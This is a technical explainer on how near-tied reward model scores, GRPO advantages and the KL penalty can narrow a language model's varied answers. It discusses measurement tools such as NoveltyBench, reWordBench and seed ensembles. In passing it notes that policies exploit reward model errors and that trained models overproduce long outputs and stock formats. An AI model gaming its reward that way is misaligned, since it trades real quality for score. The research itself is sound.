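# Near-Ties in Reward Model Scores and the Narrowing of Language Model Outputs

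## How a reward score trains a language model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how much people would like that response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Many of the prompts in this stage are open-ended, meaning they have many acceptable answers. A reward model rarely gives two different answers exactly the same score, even when readers would call them equally good, so training can favor one over the other. Researchers worry about mode collapse, in which the language model concentrates on one or a few answers even though others are as good.

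Suppose readers equally like two responses to the prompt "Write a metaphor about time." One is "Time is a river that carries each day downstream," and the other is "Time is a weaver that threads each day into one cloth." A reward model gives the river line 1.24 and the weaver line 1.20. The score gap, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, is 0.04.

These scores are illustrative, but the two images come from real outputs. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, drew 50 responses from each, and reported one large cluster around the river and a smaller one around the weaver. That description has not held up well. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and used a language model to label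 what each of 750 responses compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4%, and the weaver in 13.6%, followed by rarer images. The river and the weaver are a convenient pair to reason about, but responses about time were among the least varied across the twelve topics they tested.

### From preferences to scores

People who supply the data for a reward model usually do not write down scores. They read two responses to one prompt and pick the better. To turn these choices into numbers, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which treats each response as having a hidden strength and each choice as a noisy sign of it. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B, the chance that a judge prefers A is

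$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives exactly one half at zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only the gap between two scores enters the formula, so adding the same constant to every score changes no predicted preference. A score of 1.24 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

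The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. For each pair in the data, training minimizes the loss $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the response the judge chose and $r_r$ is the score of the one the judge rejected. The loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score and shrinks toward zero as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's.

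For the river and the weaver, the formula gives σ(0.04) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.04)) ≈ 0.51. The reward model predicts that 51 judges in 100 would pick the river and 49 the weaver. A score gap of 1 would mean 73 in 100 for the higher-scoring text, and a gap of 2 would mean 88.

No ordinary preference dataset could establish a 51% preference for one pair. Even with 10,000 independent judgments, the standard error of the measured share is half a percentage point, so 51% is only two standard errors from an even split. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments per item, far more than the three or so they report as typical, and with 25 the standard error is ten points. The 0.04 gap therefore comes from what the network has generalized from other pairs, not from counting votes on these two sentences. Two responses are a near-tie when the gap between their scores is, like this one, too small to show a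 real difference in quality.

The Bradley-Terry loss does not itself push tied answers apart. If half of all judges chose the river and half the weaver, the average loss would be lowest when the two scores were equal. In practice, the network may see few such pairs. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company built a reward model for helpfulness. Another language model judged each pair of responses four times, and the company averaged the verdicts and kept only the 66,000 pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. This filter gives cleaner labels, but the reward model learned from pairs with a clear winner, so its scores for two equally good answers are extrapolations.

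### The training objective

Once the reward model exists, developers train the language model against it. The language model in training is the policy, π, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The standard objective for one prompt is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

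and training averages it over many prompts. Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y, and the symbol 𝔼 stands for the average score over responses drawn from the policy. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is normally the language model as it stood before reinforcement learning. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

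$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL penalty is zero when the policy's distribution matches the reference model's, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model seldom produces. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of KL divergence. Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy free to move any distance from the reference model tends to exploit the reward model's errors to raise its score.

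Suppose that the river and the weaver are the only possible responses and that the reference model gives each a probability of one half. A policy that keeps these probabilities has an average reward of 1.22 and no penalty. A policy that always writes the river line has a reward of 1.24, but its KL divergence from the reference model is log 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the objective for the all-river policy is about 1.17, which is worse than the even split's 1.22. With β at 0.01, it is about 1.23, which is better. Whether the all-river policy beats the even split therefore depends on β, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range. The best policy is in general a mixture, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives a closed-form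 expression for it.

Some recent training runs use a weaker penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a coefficient of 0.001, and its developers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from a recent checkpoint instead of the original model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many developers of reasoning models have stopped using the KL penalty. Coefficients from different runs are hard to compare directly because the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, and some algorithms rescale them.

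### One step of GRPO

The objective defines what counts as a good policy, but an algorithm can only find one by sampling responses. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems, is now one of the most common algorithms for this. One step of GRPO goes as follows.

1. The current policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt.
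2. The reward model scores every response in the group.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. The result is the group-relative advantage, which standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
4. An update to the policy's weights raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

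Language models generate text in word fragments called tokens. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so the update makes the whole response more or less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance from its value when the policy generated the sample. The KL penalty in the same update pulls the policy back toward the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 8 when applying GRPO to ordinary user requests with a Bradley-Terry reward model.

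If five responses in a group of eight are the river line and three are the weaver line, the average score is 1.225. Each river response scores 0.015 above the average and each weaver response 0.025 below it, so the update makes the river line more probable and the weaver line less probable. *OR Else* (2026) defines a positive advantage as a score above the group mean and a negative advantage as a score below it. This rule has no threshold for a good enough answer. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so whenever the scores differ, at least one response gets a negative advantage.

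Whether an update makes a response more or less likely depends on the other responses in the group. If a clumsy metaphor that scores 0.40 replaces one of the five river lines, the average drops to 1.12, below the scores of both the river and weaver lines. The update then makes both of those more likely and the clumsy line less likely. This arithmetic suggests that training would first make weak answers rarer and good ones more common, and would favor some good answers over others only after the weak ones had become rare. Actual runs may be messier.

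GRPO compares each response's reward with the group average. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from which GRPO descends, instead compare it with an expected reward predicted by a second model of similar size to the policy. Dropping that model saves a good deal of memory. *DeepSeekMath* also argues that comparing responses to the same question suits reward models, because they are trained on such comparisons. This argument is sound when the gap between scores is large, but in a near-tie, GRPO trains the policy on a comparison that carries almost no information.

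### Three questions to keep apart

After this training, a policy might write about rivers nearly every time. Whether near-ties caused this depends on three things that are easy to confuse.

A count of the distinct answers that score near the top should treat responses that say the same thing in different words as one semantic class. For example, "time is a river" and "time flows like a stream" belong to the same class. The near-maximal set consists of the semantic classes whose scores lie within a stated tolerance of the highest score found for the prompt. With a tolerance of 0.05, the set includes both the river and the weaver, but with 0.03 it includes only the river. If the set holds a single class at every sensible tolerance, the reward model favors one answer by a wide margin, and near-ties do not contribute to the collapse.

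The 0.04 difference between scores in that set could reflect a slight advantage that most readers would confirm if enough of them voted, or it could come from wording, length or format rather than quality. Jiang and colleagues compared six highly ranked reward models with average human ratings and found that agreement dropped markedly among responses that people had rated as similar in quality. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because any correlation weakens once the clearly good and clearly bad cases are removed. Still, the result means that reward scores are least informative for near-ties.

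Training may greatly amplify a small difference in reward, whatever its cause. Slocum and colleagues consider a person with no strong preference between two synonyms. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a nearly even split between the words, but they argue that the optimal policy under the usual objective would almost always choose one of them. It is harder to tell how far this happens in practice, because much of the narrowing may occur before reward training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a base model (one trained only to predict text) on about a thousand example conversations, including a single metaphor that compared time to a sandwich. When asked 100 times for a metaphor about time, the model still compared it to a river in 48% of cases, even though it had not been trained with a reward signal. They also followed two families of openly documented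 models through successive training stages. Responses were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and became only modestly more similar later.

That second result is weaker than the first. Most prompts scored above 0.7 on their similarity measure, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt had a median score of 0.70 to 0.72 on that measure even when they expressed different ideas. The later training stages in those models also did not include GRPO against a reward model on open-ended prompts. Li and colleagues ran that experiment on models that had already had instruction training. On NoveltyBench, a benchmark that counts semantically distinct answers to the same request, GRPO reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's distinct answers from 5.28 to 2.08. A 70-billion-parameter model had less variety to lose and fell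 from 2.95 to 2.31.

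## Counting the distinct answers that score near the maximum

Li and colleagues found that the number of distinct answers the policy writes fell from 5.28 to 2.08, but this doesn't show how many distinct answers the reward model would have scored about as highly. If only two kinds of answer scored near the top, GRPO removed worse ones, as intended. If twenty did, it removed eighteen of them for almost no gain in reward. Telling these cases apart requires counting the high-scoring answers, whether or not the policy still writes them.

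### The count, step by step

The near-maximal set depends on a prompt $x$, a reward model $r$, a pool of responses $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Write $c(y)$ for the semantic class of a response $y$. The score of a class is the highest score of any response in it, and the set holds every class whose score comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best one:

$$R(c)=\max_{i:\;c(y_i)=c} r(x,y_i),\qquad M=\max_c R(c),\qquad N_\varepsilon=\{\,c:\;M-R(c)\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

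Finding the size of $N_\varepsilon$ takes five steps.

1. Collect a pool of responses to the prompt.
2. Group the responses into semantic classes.
3. Score every response with the reward model and give each class its best score.
4. Choose a tolerance.
5. Count the classes whose gap to the highest score is no larger than the tolerance.

The table below does this for twelve metaphors about time. All the scores are invented, and those for the river and the weaver are the same as before.

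| Class | Invented scores of its responses | Class score | Gap to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| River | 1.24, 1.18, 0.95 | 1.24 | 0 |
| Weaver | 1.20, 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.04 |
| Sculptor | 1.16, 1.02 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| Pickpocket | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Candle | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Tailor | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| A clumsy line | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| An off-topic proverb | −0.15 | −0.15 | 1.39 |

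A tolerance of 0.1 adds the sculptor to the river and the weaver, for a total of three classes. The count rises to five at 0.5 and seven at 1.0, where it includes a clumsy line that few readers would consider as good as the river. Skipping the second step would inflate these counts, because nine responses score within 0.5 of the top but four of them only reword an idea already counted.

If each class were given its average score instead of its best, the sculptor (1.09) would overtake the weaver (1.04). The best score is the more natural measure here because it shows how much reward a policy could earn with each idea. However, it favors popular classes, which get more chances at a high score. In this pool, the river has three answers and the pickpocket has one.

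### Sorting responses into classes

Two responses can make the same point in almost entirely different words, so word overlap is a poor basis for grouping. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) tried several standard text-similarity measures and found that they diverged from human judgment. The paper instead treats two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same answer.

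The team labeled 1,100 pairs of responses by this rule and used 1,000 of them to fine-tune DeBERTa-v3-large, an existing language model, to classify two responses as equivalent or not. To sort a set of responses into classes, their program compares each response in turn with a randomly chosen member of each existing class, adds it to the first class that matches, and opens a new class if none does.

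The classifier makes a fair number of mistakes. On 100 held-out pairs, the paper's main text reports 79% accuracy and its appendix 71.0%, both with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false matches) of 0.811. Liu, Xu and colleagues tested it in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) on 100 pairs drawn from the open-ended questions released by Jiang and colleagues, and found 88% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.735.

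Such errors make undercounting more likely as the number of classes grows. If the classifier wrongly matched a new idea to an unrelated class one time in eight, and its errors were independent, a new idea added to a pool with five classes would have a 49% chance of being merged into one of them. At one time in five, the chance would be 67%. The actual rate of false matches may differ from the overall error rate. Missed matches have the opposite effect, because they split one class into two. The common alternative is a cut-off on embedding similarity, but researchers disagree about where to set it.

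*NoveltyBench* samples ten responses per prompt, and its Distinct measure is the number of classes among them. Distinct takes no account of quality. Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74 distinct answers and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B only 2.49, yet the two were nearly level on the benchmark's other measure, utility, at 2.81 and 2.87. The formula for utility is

$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,n_i\,u_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{p^{\,i-1}}{1+p+\dots+p^{\,k-1}},$$

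where $k$ is the number of responses, $u_i$ is the quality of response $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is one if that response opens a new class and zero if it repeats an earlier one. The weight $w_i$ shrinks from each response to the next because $p$, set at 0.8, is the chance that a user asks for one more. With ten responses, the weight on the first is 0.224, on the second 0.179, and on the tenth 0.030. Ten rewordings of one idea with quality 8 therefore earn 1.8, and ten different ideas with quality 8 earn the full 8.

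Zhang and colleagues produced the quality numbers by scoring each response with a 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, then converting the score to a whole number from 1 to 10. They set the conversion by lining up the reward scores of 2,400 responses to MT-Bench, a standard set of test questions, with quality ratings from GPT-4. All scores between two neighboring cut-offs become the same number, so the scale already treats small gaps as ties. It is cruder than a tolerance, because two responses 0.01 apart still get different numbers if a cut-off falls between them. The paper does not list the cut-offs, so readers can't tell from the text alone whether a band is wider or narrower than, say, 0.5.

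Liu and colleagues use the same classifier and scale to measure what they call diversity coverage, which is the total quality of the distinct answers in a set divided by the highest total possible for a set of that size. Many middling answers can therefore score higher than a few excellent ones. Of the 18 openly available models they compared, OLMo 2 1B had the highest average coverage on real user requests, at 23.8%, with 42.6 distinct answers out of 50 and an average quality of 3.0. Llama 3.3 70B had 12.0% coverage, with 16.4 distinct answers and an average quality of 4.2. Neither coverage nor utility measures how many distinct answers score near the maximum.

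### Choosing the tolerance

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 52 judges in 100 would pick the higher-scoring response at a gap of 0.1, 62 at a gap of 0.5, and 73 at a gap of 1.0. A researcher looking for answers that readers would call equally good should set the tolerance near 0.1, because a few hundred votes would reveal a 62% preference, and a 73% preference is too strong to call a tie.

This translation works only if the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, and reward models differ widely in scale. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the same one-word question and scored every possible one-token answer. The standard deviation of the scores was about 3.5 for one model and under 0.04 for another. A tolerance of 0.5 would be strict for the first model but would include almost any answer for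 the second. Measuring the tolerance in standard deviations of the pool's scores would fix this, but the tolerance would no longer translate into a preference rate.

The tolerance can also be based on the reward model's error. If equally good responses typically score 0.3 apart, a gap of 0.2 is no evidence that one is better. None of the sources consulted gives a reward model's error in score units. Developers usually report accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, which cannot be converted into a score gap without further assumptions. But a researcher can estimate the error from the spread of scores among answers that are equally good by construction, or among trivial variants of a single answer.

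Christian and colleagues' tables allow a rough version of that last estimate. One 3-billion-parameter reward model scored "LOVE" at 3.250, "Love" at 2.672 and "love" at 2.281, so capitalization alone changed the score by as much as 0.97. In a 2-billion-parameter model from the same developer, the largest gap between versions of the word was 0.28.

A tolerance can also come from the training objective. For the best policy under the KL penalty, a score gap of Δ multiplies the odds between two answers, relative to their odds in the reference model, by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. A gap equal to β multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so β is a reasonable limit for gaps at which training would change the odds only modestly. Slocum and colleagues give a usual range for β of 0.01 to 0.1. The river and the weaver, 0.04 apart, both belong to the set when β is 0.1, but only the river does when β is 0.01. Readers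 would see a tie in both cases. Needless loss is most likely for answers between the two tolerances, which are too close for readers to separate but far enough apart for training to do so.

### Scoring every one-token answer

Scoring every possible answer avoids having to choose which responses go into the pool. Christian and colleagues could do this because they limited answers to a single token. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored the whole vocabulary of each reward model, about 256,000 tokens for those built on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3 family. In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a small fraction scored much higher. The highest-scoring token for the 2-billion-parameter model, "LOVE", was about seven standard deviations above the average.

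They did not group the tokens by meaning or count those near the top, but the published lists of top scores allow a count by hand for the two models above. In the table below, spelling variants such as "LOVE" and "love" form one class, as do "miracle" and "miraculous".

| Tolerance | 2-billion-parameter model (Gemma 2) | 3-billion-parameter model (Llama 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 classes: love, felicity | 1 class: freedom |
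| 0.5 | 5 classes: also sonder, wonder, hope | 4 classes: also love, life, connection |
| 1.0 | at least 8 classes: also bliss, joy, miracle | 8 classes: also imagination, opportunity, unity, loyalty |

("Sonder" is John Koenig's 2012 coinage for the realization that every passerby has a life as vivid as one's own.) The first model's count at a tolerance of 1.0 is a minimum because the published list stops at 3.859, before the edge of the tolerance. The count would also fall from eight classes to six if felicity, bliss and joy were treated as one idea.

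For this question, neither reward model scores one answer far above the rest. At a threshold of 0.5, each has four or five distinct answers near its maximum, enough that training would have to select among near-ties. The two sets barely overlap, even though one developer made both models. Love is the only class in both sets, at 0.5 and at 1.0.

The disagreement extends beyond this pair. In a second exercise, the same researchers had the ten models score about 7,500 things, people and concepts from a website where visitors vote on which of two items ranks higher. "Unconditional love" came first for five of the models, but the top answers of the others included "Compassion", "Imagination", "Sports bra" and the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The near-maximal set therefore depends on the reward model, and a count from one model is weak evidence of which answers would survive training against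 another.

### What the pool leaves out

The pool of one-token answers leaves out longer answers, which can score much higher. When Christian and colleagues allowed answers of up to three tokens for the 2-billion-parameter model, a search that swaps tokens to raise the score found "LIFE" preceded by two asterisks and followed by a full stop. This answer scored 9.445, while the best single token scored 4.562. Once it is added to the pool, every one-token answer is at least 4.88 points below the maximum, so the five classes previously counted at a tolerance of 0.5 are no longer in the near-maximum set.

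Adding one high-scoring answer has the same effect in the invented table. If someone adds a locksmith metaphor that scores 1.69, the count falls from three classes to one at a tolerance of 0.1, from five to three at 0.5, and from seven to six at 1.0. Enlarging the pool cannot lower the highest score found, but it can raise or lower the number of classes near that score.

It makes more sense to restrict the pool to responses that a competent writer or model might give than to search harder for the true maximum. Many of the highest-scoring strings in the longer searches were ungrammatical, and their scores are a poor standard for real answers. It also makes sense to report how the pool was built along with the count.

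Another way to avoid relying on the maximum score is to set the cut-off from ordinary responses. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which presents a method for training models to give varied outputs, scores five responses to each prompt from the model before that training. It sets the cut-off at the lowest of the five scores plus a fraction of the difference between their average and their highest. An extreme score outside those five doesn't affect the cut-off. But this defines "good enough" relative to the starting model's responses, so counting the answers above the cut-off doesn't measure how many are tied for best.

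A narrow policy causes a harder problem, because it never produces some of the answers that belong in the count. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy task in which the whole set is known. A program writes sequences from the letters A, B, C and D. Exactly four sequences (ACD, BDC, CAB and DBA) earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, so the near-maximal set has four members at any tolerance below 1. After training with standard Q-learning, which estimates the value of each step and takes the best, the program wrote only ACD, so a count based on its outputs would have been one instead of four.

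The same thing happens with language models. For the request "Name a shade of blue", *Forty Shades of Blue* reports 40 distinct shades in 100 responses after its training, 122% more than the starting model's count of about 18. A pool of 100 responses from the starting model would therefore have missed at least 22 shades. This does not prove that the extra shades score near the maximum, though it is hard to see why navy should score much higher than teal.

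In the one-token data, the scores of the missing answers are known. Christian and colleagues also list the twenty most likely first tokens from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, which matches their smallest reward model in size and family. The list includes love, hope and wonder but not felicity or sonder, although the reward model scores both missing words within 0.35 of its maximum. A researcher who sampled answers from the instruction-tuned model would probably miss two of the five classes at a tolerance of 0.5.

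Better sampling finds more distinct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that three leading models of the time roughly matched the variety of eight human writers when asked for a different answer each time, with the earlier answers left in the conversation. Liu and colleagues compared ways of collecting 50 answers per prompt, with the model picked at random for each prompt. Asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 distinct answers on average, while asking for every answer the model could think of gave 27.8. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on the ten-point scale, so some of the additional answers must be weak, but the figures don't measure how many score near the top. No single model dominated, and choosing the best model for each prompt would have raised coverage from 23.8% to 33.0%. A pool that mixes several models and several ways of asking is therefore safer.

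None of the sources consulted counts semantic classes near a reward model's maximum for ordinary answers of a sentence or more. Liu and colleagues had most of the data needed for such a count, with 50 answers from each of 18 models for every prompt, and a class and a reward model score for each answer. However, they summarized the scores by their average and spread. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the distinct answers to real user requests averaged 4.1 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2.7. With that much spread, many of the distinct answers would fall outside a narrow tolerance of the maximum, but the number within it has not been measured.

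## Where small score differences come from

The one-token scores from Christian and colleagues include two tokens for the word "love" that differ only by a leading space. The 2-billion-parameter reward model gives one of them 4.344 and the other 4.312. This gap of about 0.03 is nearly as large as the 0.04 between the river and the weaver, yet no reader would call one token a better answer than the other. The gap may come from rounding. Every score above 4 in that model's published list is a multiple of 1/32, the spacing of a common 16-bit number format in that range, so two different scores there can't be closer than about 0.03.

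Most gaps have other causes. The score that response $y$ gets on occasion $t$ can be written as a sum of four parts:

$$s_t(y)=q(y)+b(y)+e(y)+\epsilon_t(y).$$

The first part, $q$, is quality, meaning how much readers would like the response on average. The shared bias $b$ is credit for features unrelated to quality, such as length, format, stock phrases or common words, and it is similar in any reward model trained on similar data. The seed error $e$ comes from random details of one training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so it would be different if the developer retrained the reward model on the same data. The sampling noise $\epsilon_t$ changes each time the scorer judges the response.

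A trained reward model is a fixed function, so its scores have no sampling noise. A language model prompted to rate or compare responses (a language-model judge) usually does have sampling noise, because it generates its verdict by sampling tokens from a probability distribution.

### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Suppose the river and the weaver are equally good, but a reward model always scores the river 0.04 higher. Over 1,000 comparisons during training, the gaps add up to 40 in the river's favor, and over 10,000 they add up to 400. Now suppose a judge replaces the reward model, and its gap averages zero but varies between comparisons with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sum of its gaps has a standard deviation of about 16 after 1,000 comparisons and about 50 after 10,000, and is as likely to favor the weaver as the river. In any one comparison, the judge's noise is more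 than twelve times larger than the reward model's gap. But the standard deviation of the judge's average gap falls to 0.04 after about 160 comparisons and keeps shrinking, while the reward model's average gap stays at 0.04.

This arithmetic assumes that every comparison pushes the policy equally, which isn't guaranteed in real training. Sampling noise can also reverse the sign of an advantage in a single group, but unlike shared bias and seed error, it doesn't push the policy in a consistent direction over time.

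Both errors stay the same each time the reward model scores the same text, but a policy rarely writes the same long response twice. Part of the error depends on the wording, so it varies among the many ways of comparing time to a river and partly cancels out when the policy uses all of them. Any extra reward for the word "river" itself does not cancel out. Christian and colleagues found that reward models overvalue frequent tokens, which could give a familiar image this kind of advantage. The wording-dependent part also cancels less if training moves the policy toward the wordings that score best.

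### Changing the wording without changing the meaning

A direct test for spurious differences is to rewrite a response without changing its meaning and see whether its score changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such rewrites to RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. The rewrites included templates that add irrelevant characters, paraphrases by a language model, simulated typos, and changes specific to code, mathematics or safety prompts.

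They measured changes in ranking because few rewrites leave quality exactly the same. For example, putting quotation marks around an answer might reasonably lower its score, but putting them around both answers should not change which one ranks higher. The table below gives the drop in accuracy for some of the rewrites across seven reward models that return a single number.

| Change to the text | Smallest drop (points) | Largest drop (points) |
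|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | −4 | 2 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 1 | 2 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 8 | 16 |
| Five rounds of translation to Spanish and back | 5 | 21 |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 20 | 39 |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics problems | −1 | 23 |

Quotation marks and extra spaces barely lower accuracy, perhaps because they affect both responses in the same way. Paraphrasing, which changes each response differently, lowered the accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter model from 91% to 75%, so the ranking reversed for at least 16 pairs in 100. Those pairs had a clear winner before paraphrasing. A near-tie has almost no margin, so a paraphrase should reverse it more easily, though the benchmark contains no near-ties to confirm this.

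Some of the drop may reflect real changes in quality. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the team checked only a small sample by hand. Repeated translation also damages some texts, for example by turning "Name two animal species" into "It names two animal species."

Changing only the format of a response can change its score. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged, scores fell for correct responses and rose for wrong ones. They also found that some rewrites barely changed accuracy but changed scores a great deal.

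### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of wording. They paraphrased every response $y$ in a training set to get $\tilde{y}$, and trained a reward model to minimize the average of

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the human rating of the response. The first term fits the ratings, and the second penalizes any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The weight $\alpha$ was 10.

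Averaged over all the rewrites, the drop in accuracy shrank from 15.3 to 7.9 points on ordinary chat prompts and from 16.6 to 8.7 on harder ones. On paraphrases alone, it shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 points on ordinary chat, but barely changed on hard chat (6.6 to 6.4) and grew slightly on reasoning prompts (4.9 to 5.5). The new reward model was also 1.7 to 5.7 points less accurate on the original pairs.

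To test whether these scores led to better outputs, the team used the reward model to pick the best of 64 responses and, separately, to choose examples for fine-tuning. A language-model judge chose the resulting outputs over those from a standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. Among responses of nearly equal length, the win rate was 52% to 58% with the same judge and 47% to 54% with a second judge. With only 100 to 250 comparisons in each setting, the second judge's results are compatible with no improvement.

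This training gives phrasings in the same semantic class, such as "time is a river" and "time flows like a stream", more similar scores, which may keep the policy from settling on a phrasing that scored higher by chance. But no term in the loss compares the river metaphor with the weaver metaphor, so the score gap between those classes could remain.

### Responses that differ in style

*reWordBench* tests whether scores stay the same under rewrites that should not affect them. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether scores change when the prompt calls for a different style. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in distinct styles, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response then got its own prompt, written to make that style the appropriate one. For a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", for example, one prompt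 asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

The best of 24 reward models scored the response that fit the prompt above one that did not 69.97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models had to pick the best of all four responses, the highest accuracy was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. All four responses answer the same task, and an automated check and a partial human check screened them for quality, so most of these mistakes concern style. In half of the cases, a style the prompt did not ask for scored higher than the one it did.

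Zhou and Li also wrote each prompt in three equivalent ways. The most accurate reward model, with 8 billion parameters, put the four responses in the same order under all three phrasings for 57.95% of prompts. Random orderings would match less than 1% of the time, so the model's rankings carry information. But for the other 42%, rephrasing the prompt made at least two responses change places. The effect is the same each time a given phrasing is used, so a developer who trains on only one phrasing would not notice it.

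RMGAP scores responses only against prompts that specify a style. It doesn't show which style would score highest when the prompt leaves the choice to the writer and several styles could be equally good.

### Reward models that differ only in their random seed

A random seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run. In 2023, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured how much the seed matters in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained a base language model five times from scratch, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

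All 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference data. For the largest size, with 3 billion parameters, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.8 points for summaries and 0.6 for assistant replies. But two reward models with different base models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models' scores agreed to some extent. Accuracy on preference pairs is therefore a poor guide to which of many similar responses will score highest. The disagreement was smaller when reward models shared a base model, and it grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

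Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces seed error, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles produced better policies than single reward models. But the bias that the models shared remained. Policies trained against ensembles still wrote overly long summaries when rewarded for summary quality and overly short ones when rewarded for factual accuracy, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats.

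In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) fitted ten reward models to the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs and compared their scores on RewardBench. The median variance among the ten scores for one response was above 3.8 in all four categories, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this variance could come from constant offsets between the models, which would be harmless. Such offsets don't affect the gap between the scores of the better and worse responses, but that gap also varied substantially among the ten models.

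These ten models share one frozen network and differ only in the final layer, which turns the network's output into a score. Their spread therefore leaves out differences between base models, which mattered most in the 2023 study. But the final layers trained for only half a pass over the data, so some of the spread may be left over from their random starting weights. For both reasons, the standard deviation of 2 is a rough guide to how much full retraining would change a score.

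Even a much smaller spread would matter in a near-tie. If the river outscored the weaver by an average of 0.04 over many retrained reward models, with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 47 in 100 of those models would score the weaver higher. A developer normally trains against one reward model, so the same seed error affects the whole run. Banerjee and colleagues simulated this with three answers of known quality and 1,000 sets of noisy scores. In 39% of cases, a policy fitted to a single set did worse than choosing among the answers at random, though that figure depends on the noise they chose.

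### Judges that sample their verdicts

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open language models as judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. When the judges had to choose between two chatbot conversations or call a tie, the most consistent one, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

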